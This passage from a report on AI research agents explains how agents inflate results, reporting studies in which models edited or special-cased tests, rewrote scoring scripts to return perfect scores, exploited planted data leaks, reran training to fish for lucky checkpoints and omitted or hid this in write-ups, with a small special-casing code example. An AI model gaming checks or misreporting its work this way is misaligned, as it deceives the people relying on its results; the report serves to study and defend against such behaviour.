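These findings all come from older models. The *MLR-Bench* and *EXP-Bench* cases involve models from early 2025, and *PRBench* tested models from around the start of 2026. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that almost all the published tests of research agents it reviews, including *PRBench*, used models older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

Hardcoding seems to be much rarer in the most recent evaluations. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) found hardcoded results in only 2 of 135 submissions by nine strong agents, although many more had other integrity problems. Alfaqeeh and colleagues analyzed the same benchmark more closely and report that submissions almost never failed the criteria for hardcoded values. However, *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, which tested three frontier agents across 13 areas of computer science in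 the first half of 2026, lists fabricated results among its main concerns.

Better models probably explain part of the low count, but the conditions also helped. Lee and colleagues downloaded the necessary data and code before each session, asked scientists how much computing power the task needed, and set no time limit. They also told the agents in advance that every number in the paper had to match an entry in the logs. In the earlier studies, agents typically started making up data or results after encountering a missing library, a crash or a program that ran too slowly, and this setup made several of those problems less likely. An agent that has to find its own data and finish overnight on a shared server may still behave more like the agents in those studies.

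The low count could also leave out cases that judges put in another category. If an agent replaces a model with a random stand-in, as in version B, a judge might record a mismatch between the paper and its code instead of a hardcoded result. The count is therefore good evidence that strong agents seldom hardcode their final scores, but weaker evidence that they have stopped simulating the parts of an experiment they could not get to work.

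## Special-cased tests and altered scoring code

Programs check much of an agent's work by running tests or computing a metric, and code can pass the tests or score well without solving the problem. An agent can therefore report a misleadingly high score without inventing any data.

### Passing a test and meeting the specification

A specification describes what code should do for every input, while a test checks one input. Suppose the group studying deceptive chatbots needs a function that returns the median of several scores, and its tests require 2 for (1, 2, 3), 4 for (4, 4, 4) and 5 for (9, 1, 5). This function passes all three.

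```python
def median(values):
    known = {(1, 2, 3): 2, (4, 4, 4): 4, (9, 1, 5): 5}
    return known.get(tuple(values), values[0])
```

The function looks up its input in a table and, if the input isn't there, returns the input's first value. For three seeds with accuracies of 69.1, 70.6 and 70.2, it returns 69.1 instead of the median, 70.2, and nobody would find that odd. This is *special-casing*, in which code recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers without solving the general problem.

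Passing tests is usually decent evidence. If a function is wrong on a share e of the inputs it will meet in use, and somebody draws k test inputs at random from those same inputs, the function passes every test with probability

(1 − e)^k.

A function that is wrong on 30% of inputs would pass ten such tests less than 3% of the time. That figure holds only if the function was written independently of the test inputs. The lookup table is wrong on most inputs but always passes, because whoever wrote it could see the tests. Researchers keep test data out of a model's training for the same reason.

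### Inputs, tests and scores

Special-casing leaves the tests unchanged. An agent can also edit the tests, by deleting one that fails or changing its expected answer. *Evaluator tampering* means changing the code that computes or reports the score.

Special-casing, deleting tests and altering the scoring code could each raise the deception classifier's accuracy above 70%. If the agent stored the answers to the 1,000 test transcripts in the classifier's code, the score would be 100%. Deleting the 200 hard transcripts from the test file would give 77.5%, the same as when a swallowed exception skips them. Editing the scoring formula to count half of the 300 errors as correct would give 85%. In the last two cases, rerunning the original tests and scoring script would return the score to 70%. Special-casing would pass the original tests too, so somebody would have to test the classifier on new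 transcripts to detect it.

Machine learning work is especially vulnerable to tampering with scoring code. Nobody knows an experiment's result in advance, so a false score of 85% does not look wrong. The scoring script often sits next to the training code in a folder the agent may edit, because the agent has to run it after each change. The agent may also have a good reason to edit the script, such as fixing a wrong file path. The US standards agency NIST advises that scoring functions must capture the evaluator's intent and resist subversion, which it considers particularly hard when a model can write and run code.

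Many scoring programs can be exploited even if nobody edits them. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for agents that work at a command line. Leading models could exploit the checks in 323 tasks (16%), given only the task description. This figure does not measure how often agents exploit such checks in ordinary use.

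### Tasks that only a violation can pass

Special-casing is hard to measure because someone has to read the code to tell whether a passing solution is legitimate. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by using tests that contradict the written specification, so no legitimate solution can pass. A language model altered the tests for 103 short programming problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench and 349 repairs to real software from SWE-bench. The "one-off" version of each task changes one expected answer. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds a second that requires a different answer for the same input.

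The researchers removed SWE-bench tasks whose altered tests still passed with the original correct fix or with the code left unchanged. They could not do this for LiveCodeBench, which lacks standard solutions. Agents could read and edit the tests, and resubmit after a failure. Their instructions told them to put the specification first, not to change the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was flawed. An agent's cheating rate is therefore the share of tasks it passes, and the ideal is zero.

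On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the eight models cheated 38% of the time on average, with GPT-5 at 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 at 50% and o3 at 49%. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Part of that difference is probably because the model had no tools in the standard LiveCodeBench setup, so it could not edit the test files. Cheating was more common on tasks that were easy in their original form, so difficulty alone does not seem to cause it.

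Editing the tests accounted for more than 79% of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder on the conflicting tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. Besides editing tests and special-casing, they wrote objects that compare as equal to anything, or functions that keep track of earlier calls and return a different result the next time. A ban on editing tests does not cover the other methods.

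"Cheating" may be too strong a word for some of these passes. Claude Sonnet 3.7 once reversed a faulty test and explained in a comment why the original could not be correct. That broke an explicit rule, but anyone reading the changes would have learned of it. Claude Opus 4.1 once kept an outdated setting that it had been told to replace, citing backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues are unsure whether the model invented that excuse or misunderstood the task. The rates also apply only to tasks that cannot be passed honestly. In research, the nearest equivalent is probably an agent told to beat a baseline with a method that is worse than the baseline.

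Several changes reduced the cheating, at different costs:

- **Instructions.** On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, the loosest wording told agents to follow the specification and pass all the tests. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of them. With the strict wording, it cheated on 1%, and o3 on 33%. On SWE-bench, the wording mattered much less: a looser version raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66%.
- **Access to the tests.** Hiding them brought cheating close to zero but also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks. Making them read-only preserved honest performance and worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which mainly edited tests, but it did not prevent special-casing.
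- **A way out.** When agents could flag a faulty task for a human and end the session, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less.
- **Fewer attempts.** Allowing only one submission lowered the average rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 38% to 33%, while honest passes on the original tasks fell from 83% to 80%.

A second model was better at detecting cheating in short programs than in long ones. Claude monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench, but 42–65% on SWE-bench. The backward-compatibility excuse was one of those that led the monitor to miss cheating.

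### Research tasks with a visible scoring script

Fixing software is only loosely similar to running experiments. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes tasks closer to machine learning research. OpenAI's o3 reward-hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad collection of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, the rate was more than 43 times as high, or about 30%. In some runs, the model altered the scoring code so that it always returned a perfect result. In others, it retrieved the correct answer that the scoring program had already computed.

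On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually reward-hacked in every run. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes a task with a reward-hacking rate of almost 100%, in which the agent has to speed up a fine-tuning script without changing the resulting weights by more than a small tolerance. The scoring script times the training and compares the new weights with reference weights. An agent can pass both checks by returning a copy of the reference weights without doing any training.

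METR suggests that o3 hacked more often on RE-Bench than on HCAST because it could read the entire scoring function on RE-Bench, which made the function easier to bypass and may have led it to consider doing so. The RE-Bench tasks were also harder and used different agent software. The ratio of 43 is also uncertain because the evaluators searched the two sets differently. On HCAST, they used a language model to flag suspicious runs. On RE-Bench, they inspected unusually high scores by hand and then read every run in the three groups of tasks where they had found hacking. They warn that both methods may have missed many cases.

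Telling o3 not to cheat barely helped. The evaluators tried several added instructions on one task, with 20 runs each. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by an AI safety nonprofit, reports that o3 hacked in 16 of 20 runs with the original prompt and in 19 of 20 when the evaluators asked it to use methods the task's designer probably intended. Chance could explain the increase. When they presented the task as helping scientists whose work had real consequences, o3 still hacked in 14 of 20 runs.

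The strict wording in *ImpossibleBench* worked far better on short programs, perhaps because it told the agent to stop and explain. The added instructions on RE-Bench ruled out a method, but the agent still had to produce a score. Woo and colleagues' agents also stopped inventing files when their software told them to report the failure. This explanation is still a guess, because the experiments used different models and tasks.

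The problem persists in newer models. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model had the highest cheating rate of any publicly tested model. It exploited faults in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and then tried to hide what it had done.

The cheating also made the model's ability hard to measure. METR's main metric is the 50% time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* gives the estimate as 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. METR considers neither estimate reliable.

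### What locking the scoring script costs

An agent that can edit the scoring script may tamper with it, so the obvious remedy is to compute the score with a copy kept elsewhere. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measured how much this helps and how much it slows the work. The agents had to improve a model on one of three tasks: predicting credit risk from a table, classifying small images, or judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. Each run started in a fresh folder with the data, a training script and a scoring script.

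The researchers tracked evaluator tampering separately from leakage, which here means training code reading the test data. They detected tampering by comparing the scoring script with its original version and the reported score with a trusted one. For leakage, they logged every file the code opened. They tested four setups, with the scoring locked, access to the test data blocked, both, or neither. They first used a scripted attacker that attempted both kinds of cheating, then language model agents that had only been asked to improve the metric.

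| Access regime | Scripted attacker: tampering succeeds | Scripted attacker: leakage succeeds | Language model agents: compromised runs | Added running time with those agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything open | 100% | 100% | 50% | – |
| Scoring locked | 0% | 100% | 0% | About 25–31% |
| Test data blocked | 100% | 0% | 50% | A few percent |
| Both protections | 0% | 0% | 0% | About 25–31% |

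The zeros under locked scoring follow from the design, because those regimes replace the reported score with the trusted one. The 50% result and the running time are more informative. With a control agent that changed nothing, both protections together added only about 2% to the running time. Language model agents triggered more rounds of scoring, so the extra checks took more time in total.

A mismatch between the reported and trusted scores is not enough to prove tampering. In the open regime, the two differed in 7 of 120 control runs with one model and 4 of 120 with the other, although nobody had edited anything. Atinafu and Cohen labelled these runs inconclusive, and their detectors raised no false alarms.

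The 50% is harder to interpret. It pools two agent designs with equal numbers of runs, so it could mean that one design edited the scoring script every time and the other never did. Both language models, TinyLlama and Qwen1.5-7B, were small and old, and some of their edits may have been clumsy attempts to help. Still, the reported scores in tampered runs tended to be well above the trusted ones. No agent tried to read the test data during training, which may reflect the models' weakness more than restraint. Locking the scoring also doesn't remove shortcuts in the data itself. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) found that stronger agents exploited such shortcuts in 57.1% of runs despite a read-only scoring script.

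### The AI CUDA Engineer

An automated search can also find a flaw in its scoring program by itself. In February 2025, the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a graphics processor. Language models translated a PyTorch operation into a kernel, and a scoring program timed the kernel and checked its output against PyTorch's. The system then showed the models earlier correct kernels, sorted from slowest to fastest, and asked for better ones. Halfacree (2025) reports in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* that the company claimed its kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch.

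Sakana had already discarded some early results because the system had reused the output of a previous PyTorch run. After the announcement, outside analysts could not confirm the speed-ups, and within days the company published a correction. It admitted that the system had found a memory exploit in the scoring code that let it avoid the correctness check "in a number of cases", and that the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. The company apologised and promised to revise its results. The corrected paper, *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), describes the share of affected cases as small and credits a Twitter user with helping to identify the exploit.

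A small share can still do a lot of damage when a search keeps the fastest result. The system produced about 30,000 kernels for 250 tasks, or roughly 120 per task. If each kernel had an independent 1% chance of skipping the correctness check, the chance that at least one of 120 did so would be

1 − 0.99^120 ≈ 70%.

A kernel that skips the check doesn't have to do the calculation, so it could easily be the fastest. The search might then show it to the models as a good example. The largest speed-ups are therefore the least trustworthy. The median speed-up, reported as 1.34 times across all tasks, is less sensitive to a few implausible values, though it comes from the same scoring program.

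Repairing the scoring code did not make the measured speed-ups reliable, because many of the benchmark's tasks were faulty too. Seven months later, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reported an average speed-up of 3.13 times for a new version of the system on 200 of the tasks. The average fell to 1.49 times when the compromised tasks, nearly half of the total, were excluded. Some of these tasks used a needlessly slow PyTorch version for comparison, and others had correct outputs so close to zero that rounding error could hide a wrong calculation.

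One compromised task included a softmax, an operation that turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1. The list contained a single number, so its share was always 1. A kernel that hard-coded this value ran almost 124 times as fast as PyTorch. The kernel was arguably correct for every input, but its speed does not measure how well the system optimises useful calculations.

The researchers' replacement benchmark tests each kernel with several starting conditions and input sizes, and the best speed-ups on it were about 2.5 times. The original project's results page, by Lange and colleagues, still lists speed-ups of up to 381 times. Other researchers still use the published kernels for comparison. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compared against them on 59 problems, but screened them first. Whenever the fastest supposedly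 correct kernel gamed the benchmark or merely called PyTorch, the paper used the next fastest instead.

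## Leaked test data and choosing the best test score

Even a correct scoring script that nobody can edit will overstate accuracy if test data leaked into training or the group used test scores to choose a version of the classifier. Both can easily happen by accident.

### Routes from the test set to the model

The simplest leak is when the same transcript is in both the training set and the test set. It is harder to notice a leak when the two sets contain different transcripts from the same user. Suppose the 10,000 transcripts come from 2,000 users, with five transcripts each. If the code splits the transcripts at random, 99.8% of the test transcripts will have at least one other transcript by the same user in the training set. The classifier can then learn to recognise users by their spelling and predict deception from which users tend to get deceptive answers. This raises the test score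 but doesn't help the classifier with new users.

Near-duplicates cause the same problem even when they come from different users. A chatbot may give hundreds of people almost the same answer, so two transcripts may differ only in a date or a greeting. A search for identical rows will miss these transcripts.

Some inputs also encode the label. If the human readers saved deceptive transcripts in files whose names begin with "flag", and the code adds the file name to the text, the classifier can rely on the name alone. Its accuracy would be close to 100%, which most people would find suspicious. A weaker clue, such as readers' notes that are longer for deceptive transcripts, might give a believable 85%. A useful check is whether the input will exist when somebody uses the classifier on a new conversation.

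Leakage can also occur in preprocessing, the steps that prepare data for training. Computing the average transcript length over all 10,000 transcripts lets the test set influence training slightly, but usually does little harm. Using all 10,000 labels to pick the 200 words that best separate deceptive from honest transcripts is much worse. Some of those words separate the test transcripts only by luck, which inflates the classifier's test score. Two lines of code in the wrong order can cause this mistake.

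The last route is repeated use of the test score. Each look at the score reveals a little about the test labels, even if no test transcript enters the training set.

### How much twins and repeated tries add

Suppose 300 of the 1,000 test transcripts have a twin in the training set with the same label. The classifier answers those 300 by looking up the twin, and it gets 70% of the other 700 right. Its reported accuracy is

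(300 + 0.7 × 700) / 1,000 = 79%.

The extra 9 points are the share of twins multiplied by the classifier's true error rate, 0.3 × 0.3, assuming that the 300 are as hard as the rest. Weak classifiers therefore gain more than strong ones: one with a true accuracy of 55% would gain 13.5 points, and one at 90% would gain 3. Leakage can also reverse a ranking, because a classifier that does not memorise and has a true accuracy of 75% would score below this one's 79%.

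The validation score would not reveal the problem, because a random split puts about the same share of twins in the validation set. That score would also be about 79%, and the group would probably take the agreement as a good sign.

Now suppose the test set has no twins, but the group tries 20 variants of the classifier and reports the best test score. All 20 have a true accuracy of 70%, so the differences between their scores are pure chance. Let σ be the standard error of one score, m the expected largest value among that many draws from a standard bell curve, and ρ the correlation between the errors of any two variants. The best score is then too high by, on average,

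σ × √(1 − ρ) × m.

With 1,000 test transcripts, σ is about 1.45 points, and for 20 variants m is about 1.87. If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and the best score is expected to be about 2.7 points too high, so the group would report about 72.7% for a method that made no improvement.

Choosing the variant with the best test score inflates that score most when the variants' scores vary independently. Here, all the variants are tested on the same 1,000 transcripts, so if the test set happens to contain many easy ones, every variant scores well and none gains an advantage over the others. The more similar the variants are, the less choosing among them inflates the best score.

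| Variants tried | Excess with independent errors | Excess with correlation 0.5 | Excess with correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.7 points | 1.2 points | 0.5 points |
| 20 | 2.7 points | 1.9 points | 0.9 points |
| 100 | 3.6 points | 2.6 points | 1.1 points |
| 1,000 | 4.7 points | 3.3 points | 1.5 points |

The excess grows slowly with the number of tries but quickly as the test set shrinks. With 100 test transcripts instead of 1,000, the best score among 20 independent variants would be about 8.6 points too high. Choosing the variant by its validation score avoids the problem. That validation score is then inflated, but the chosen variant's test score still averages 70%, as long as nobody runs another round of selection after seeing it.

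### Three planted shortcuts

An agent running overnight can try hundreds of variants and may also find any leak in the data. Prasad and colleagues built BaitBench, released in August 2026, to measure how often agents use such leaks when they are free to ignore them. Each of its three tasks is a synthetic table with 50 numeric features and a target to predict, in sizes of 100, 10,000 and 100,000 rows. The agent receives 80% of the rows for training and 20% as a public test set. It edits one code file and can run a read-only scoring script any number of times. The researchers also score the final code on a hidden set with the shortcut removed.

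In the entity-overlap task, the rows come in groups that share a source, such as one user or one device, and each row carries an identifier for its source. The target for a row from entity e is

y = β·x + b_e + noise,

where x is the list of 50 features and β a fixed list of weights. A model can learn β·x honestly. The entity offset b_e is a random number that has nothing to do with the features, so the only way to learn it is to see other targets from the same entity. Each entity has four rows in the training set and one in the public test set. An agent can therefore average the four known targets and use the result as its prediction. The hidden set contains only new entities, for which there is nothing to average.

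The way the data is constructed makes this tempting. About 40% of the variance in the target comes from the features, 40% from the offset and 20% from noise. The score is the root mean squared error, which is roughly the typical size of a miss. If the total variance is 1, a perfect model that uses only the features has an error of √0.6, or 0.77. Averaging four targets lowers the error to about √(0.2 + 0.2/4), or 0.50.

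The near-duplicate task has no identifiers. Each public test row is nearly identical to four training rows and has exactly the same target as they do, so copying the target of the closest training row gives an error of zero. The target includes a random part that can't be predicted from the features, so a model that doesn't exploit the duplicates can't get an error much below 0.8.

In the third task, the features are random noise and each label is a coin flip, so an honest agent would report that nothing predicts the label. An agent can still raise the public score by using the test labels directly or by trying many variants. In the smallest version, the public test set has 20 rows, so the best of 20 random guessers would be expected to score about 71%. With 20,000 rows, the best of 20 would be expected to score only about 50.7%.

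The researchers tested seven agents, with 180 planned runs for each. Half the runs used plain instructions to improve the score. The other half added a validity rule against counting an improvement as a success if it seemed to depend on leakage, duplication, entity overlap or a similar shortcut. Two language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, judged every run from its trace, its final code and its scores on both test sets. On average, the two judges classified 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking.

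| Agent | Reward hacking, plain instructions | Reward hacking, with the validity rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All seven | 60.2% | 54.0% |

Kimi's low rate is weak evidence of good practice, because 99 of its 178 judged runs recorded no experiments. In the other 79, its rate was 46.8%.

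The rate was 82.5% on the entity-overlap task, 72.5% on near-duplicates and 16.3% on the task without a signal. On that last task, agents often read the test labels and used them to compare candidate models, which their instructions forbade. The 16.3% excludes such cases if the submitted code was free of the leak and its hidden score was near chance, because the judges did not count them as reward hacking.

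Across the three tasks, the rate fell from 70.7% with 100 rows to 47.9% with 100,000. Prasad and colleagues suggest that a legitimate signal is easier to fit in a larger dataset. The entity-overlap task did not follow this pattern, perhaps because averaging the known targets is the easiest way to get a good score at any dataset size.

On the task scored by accuracy, the median drop from the public to the hidden set was 25 points for runs classified as reward hacking and half a point for the rest. On the other two tasks, the median error rose by 1.005 in the first group and 0.012 in the second. The judges had seen the hidden scores, so the gap between the groups partly reflects how they classified the runs and doesn't independently confirm their verdicts. The drops still show how much the public scores overstated performance.

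### What warnings and reflection changed

The validity rule lowered the overall rate by 6.2 points. Much of that drop came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell by 24.4 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate fell by 8.9 points. DeepSeek's rate rose by 8.3 points, but this could be due to chance.

The rule had more effect on what agents wrote. Prasad and colleagues compared pairs of runs on the same data, one with the rule and one without, in which the agent used a shortcut both times. With the rule, the share of runs that described the shortcut as a successful method fell from 55.5% to 36.6%, and the share that openly called it invalid or doubtful rose from 9.7% to 26.5%. All these agents still submitted the shortcut. Admitting the problem in the write-up helps readers but doesn't make the score more reliable.

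The researchers also asked four of the agents to reflect after each experiment. The agent had to mark its result as valid, invalid or unsure and give a one-line reason, and it was not allowed to keep an experiment it had marked invalid. Among runs that recorded at least one experiment, the judge found reward hacking in 40 of 71 with reflection (56.3%) and 35 of 63 without it (55.6%). The samples are too small to rule out a modest benefit, but a large one is unlikely.

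This was disappointing because adding one instruction to log every experiment had seemed to stop the cheating in an earlier pilot, where agents had to improve a small language model's performance on a mathematics test. Agents cheated in two of three runs without the instruction and in none of three with it, but with so few runs, the difference could easily have been luck.

Another language model read what the agents wrote in the 681 runs that both judges had classified as reward hacking. In 59.3% of these runs, the agent named the specific shortcut or questioned whether the method was valid. The paper also reports "any awareness" in 92.4%, but this includes general remarks about overfitting (fitting the quirks of particular data). An agent could make such remarks without noticing the planted leak, so the lower figure is the better guide. DeepSeek described the shortcut as a success in 77.9%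 of its runs in this set and questioned it in 1.1%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 43.2% and 34.7%.

### Is 57.1% a fair figure?

The agents were told to maximise the public score, and the shortcuts did so. The plain instructions didn't mention new entities, and their sample log included "try target mean by group" as an example experiment, though it was marked as discarded. Using an entity's history is also appropriate in some tasks. A shop predicting what its existing customers will spend should look at what each of them spent before. The entity offset is a leak only if the score is meant to measure performance on new customers.

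In the runs with the validity rule, the rate was still 54.0%, even though the rule explicitly mentioned entity overlap and duplication and required agents to report any result that depended on them. So unclear instructions can explain only a small part of the behaviour for most of these agents, though perhaps a large part for GPT-5.4.

A more serious problem is that the judges defined reward hacking broadly. They counted deliberate exploits, but also clean code whose score collapsed on the hidden set after ordinary optimisation. Some standard methods predict a row's target from the most similar training rows, so they use near-duplicates even if the agent never notices any. At least one judge saw the exploit directly in the submitted code in 409 of the 681 agreed cases, or 60%. Some of the remaining 40% may be honest mistakes, which are hard to avoid on the smallest entity-overlap tables because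 they contain only 20 entities from which to learn 50 weights. The 57.1% is therefore a good estimate of how often these agents submitted an invalid score, but it probably overstates how often they knowingly cheated.

Both judges are language models from families that the benchmark also tested, so the researchers had a third model, GLM-5.2, judge every run again. It classified 59.5% of runs as reward hacking and agreed with each original judge more than 93% of the time. The researchers also found no significant evidence that either original judge favoured models from its own family. However, models that read the same evidence under the same instructions can make the same mistake. The only human check covered 25 cases, deliberately concentrated on difficult ones, and each judge matched the human label in 19. The judges disagreed most about the task without a signal, and excluding it raises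 the overall rate of reward hacking to 77.5%.

All seven agents also run on models that their developers have since replaced. The results give little reason to assume that better models alone will solve the problem, since Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate of all, above the smaller Sonnet model. But GPT-5.4 responded much more to the warning in the validity rule than competing models did, and newer models may well have improved in this respect.

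### Tests for peeking

BaitBench put the test labels in a file that the agents could open. Luo and colleagues tested whether two systems that write whole papers, The AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory, look at test data while training a model. Agent Laboratory is an open-source system that can take a research project from the literature review to the finished report.

The researchers invented a task because a language model may have seen the test answers for an existing dataset in its own training data. Each item is a sequence of coloured shapes, which is accepted or rejected according to a hidden rule. The rule combines several conditions, for example that the sequence contains exactly three triangles and that its fourth shape is red.

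To test for peeking, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test set without telling the systems. A model that has learned the hidden rule perfectly will disagree with every flipped label, so its measured accuracy will be 80% or 70%. A model can score well above that only if it has information about the flipped labels or if somebody has changed the test set.

Neither system peeked at the test data in any of its 20 runs, but several runs exceeded the ceiling because the systems had changed the data. Agent Laboratory once scored 71% where the ceiling was 70%, after testing on only part of the dataset. In another run, it generated its own dataset, citing faster training or prototyping in its logs. It disclosed neither change in the resulting papers. The AI Scientist-v2 used a subset of the data or made up its own in five runs. In four of these, it reported accuracies between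 97% and 100%, although the ceilings were 70% or 80%. It also sometimes left these changes out of its papers.

A reader who did not know about the flipped labels would think the result was excellent, since a score of 100% is possible on an ordinary dataset. Luo and colleagues could recognise it as false only because they had built the task.

The evidence against peeking is somewhat weaker than it looks, because leakage shows in a score only when the score exceeds the ceiling. Nine of Agent Laboratory's runs scored below 60%, and a run that had learned a few hundred of the 10,000 test labels and little else would have stayed well below 70%. Still, no case was found in 40 runs, so peeking was clearly not the main problem with these two systems.

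### Selection by test score

Both systems used the test score to choose between experiments. Each has an internal scoring step that compares finished attempts and selects which to develop or report, and that step has access to the test results. To measure how much the test results affect the selection, Luo and colleagues took five attempts from each of 20 research projects, chosen so that their training, validation and test scores all gave the same ranking. They then made a second version with only the test scores reversed, so that the attempt with the best training and validation results had the worst test result.

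Both systems' choices changed when the test scores were reversed, so they were not ignoring those scores. The AI Scientist-v2 chose the attempt with the best training and validation scores in 82.0% of 200 trials with the original test scores, and in 31.5% after the reversal. It never chose the attempt with the worst training and validation scores under the original test scores, but did so 49.0% of the time after the reversal gave that attempt the best test score. Agent Laboratory's choices changed less. It chose the top attempt 78.5% of the time before the reversal and 43.5% after, and the bottom attempt 1% of the time before and 10% after.

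Preferring the attempt with the higher test score is a defensible way to pick a model. A high training score with a low test score usually indicates overfitting, and a researcher who saw that pattern would also hesitate to choose that model. The mistake is presenting the chosen model's score on that same test set as an independent measurement.

The experiment measured the systems' preferences, not how much they inflated any result. The formula for repeated tries suggests that the inflation here would often be small. If five equally good attempts each had a true accuracy of 70%, the best score would be about half a point too high on a test set of 10,000 items and more than 5 points too high on one of 100. The finished paper includes only the best attempt, so an auditor needs the logs to count the attempts.

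Luo and colleagues also tested how the systems choose datasets. They offered 20 versions of the shapes task, from easy to extremely hard, and asked the systems to pick four. When the list included the best known score on each dataset, 47.1% of The AI Scientist-v2's choices were in the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18.0% without those scores. Choosing easy datasets makes a method look more capable than it is, even though no test data has leaked and the reported accuracy may be correct. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four datasets on the list, regardless of which they were.

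The order in which metrics were listed also affected which ones Agent Laboratory reported. The researchers defined two equally reasonable versions of accuracy, one giving more weight to sequences with many shapes and the other to sequences with many colours. When the shape version was listed first, Agent Laboratory reported only that version in all 20 runs, even when the colour version would have given a better score. When the colour version was first, it usually reported both. The AI Scientist-v2 often reported both, and sometimes replaced them with its own measures. Neither system seemed to choose metrics because they gave better scores.

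### The best of many near-identical runs

Researchers can also select a lucky score by running one method many times and keeping the best result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes this happening with much stronger models in InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI. The agents had to invent a better method of post-training, the stage that refines a language model after it has learned from a large body of text. The baseline was a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, taken from a recent paper that the agents had not seen. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

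Neither agent found a method comparable to the human one. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, a figure that corrects for slower training and excludes improvements outside the task. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both agents nevertheless reported inflated scores. When they stopped making progress, they repeated almost the same training run many times so that random variation would eventually produce a good result. According to the transcripts, both recognised that this would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of the model saved during training). In its write-up, it mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some metrics, while GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention its reruns in its own.

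The deception classifier's five training runs had a standard deviation of 0.7 points. If the group ran the same code with 20 seeds and kept the best score, it could expect about 71.3% instead of 70% without changing the method. The best checkpoint might be slightly better than the others on new transcripts, and a company that only wants a good classifier could reasonably use it. But the comparison between methods would still be unfair, because the baseline had one run and the new method had 20. A fair test would give both the same number of runs and report the average of each.

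Owen and Bye call the reruns likely reward hacking, but are unsure how far the reruns reflect intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. They excluded the resulting gains from the final scores. The evidence comes from two agents on one task, so it cannot establish how common the practice is, but it shows that a model can identify selection on noise, do it anyway, and leave it out of the report.

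Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, took the same test. Their training data was more recent and probably included the paper with the human method, a leak that no split of the test data could prevent. Both models showed signs of having memorised the paper's details. Astra achieved the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding the human method. Its write-up did not name the method, although the agent had searched the starting code for it. Owen and Bye attribute most of the score to memorisation, so the score is a poor measure of whether Astra can invent a method. Even with this advantage, neither model fully matched the original result.

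## Papers that do not match the code and logs behind them

Even when the code trains a classifier properly, tests it once on clean data and logs a correct score, the AI agent can still make a false claim about that score in the paper.

### How a correct score becomes a false claim

The paper may describe a method that the code did not run. Suppose the group planned to train five versions of the deception classifier and have them vote on each transcript, but the final script trains only one. The 70% result is a correct measurement of that single classifier. If the paper still describes the vote, readers will credit that result to voting, and some will train five classifiers for a benefit that nobody measured.

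A paper may also claim results for planned runs that never happened. Suppose the group plans to test the classifier on chatbots A, B and C, but the runs for C never start. The paper correctly reports the average over the finished runs, but adds that the accuracy held for all three chatbots. A company that uses chatbot C would then wrongly believe that the classifier had been tested on it.

The paper may also report a real number from the logs but describe it incorrectly. Suppose a new version of the classifier trains less steadily than the old one, and three seeds give 73.0%, 69.2% and 67.8%. The mean is 70.0%, but the paper reports 73% as the mean of three seeds. A rival method with a true mean of 72% then looks worse, although it is better. Searching the log for 73.0 won't reveal the error, because the number appears there as the result of one seed.

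Somebody has to compare the paper with the code and the logs to find these errors. Rerunning the code alone will not expose them, because nothing is wrong with the code.

### Fifteen open problems

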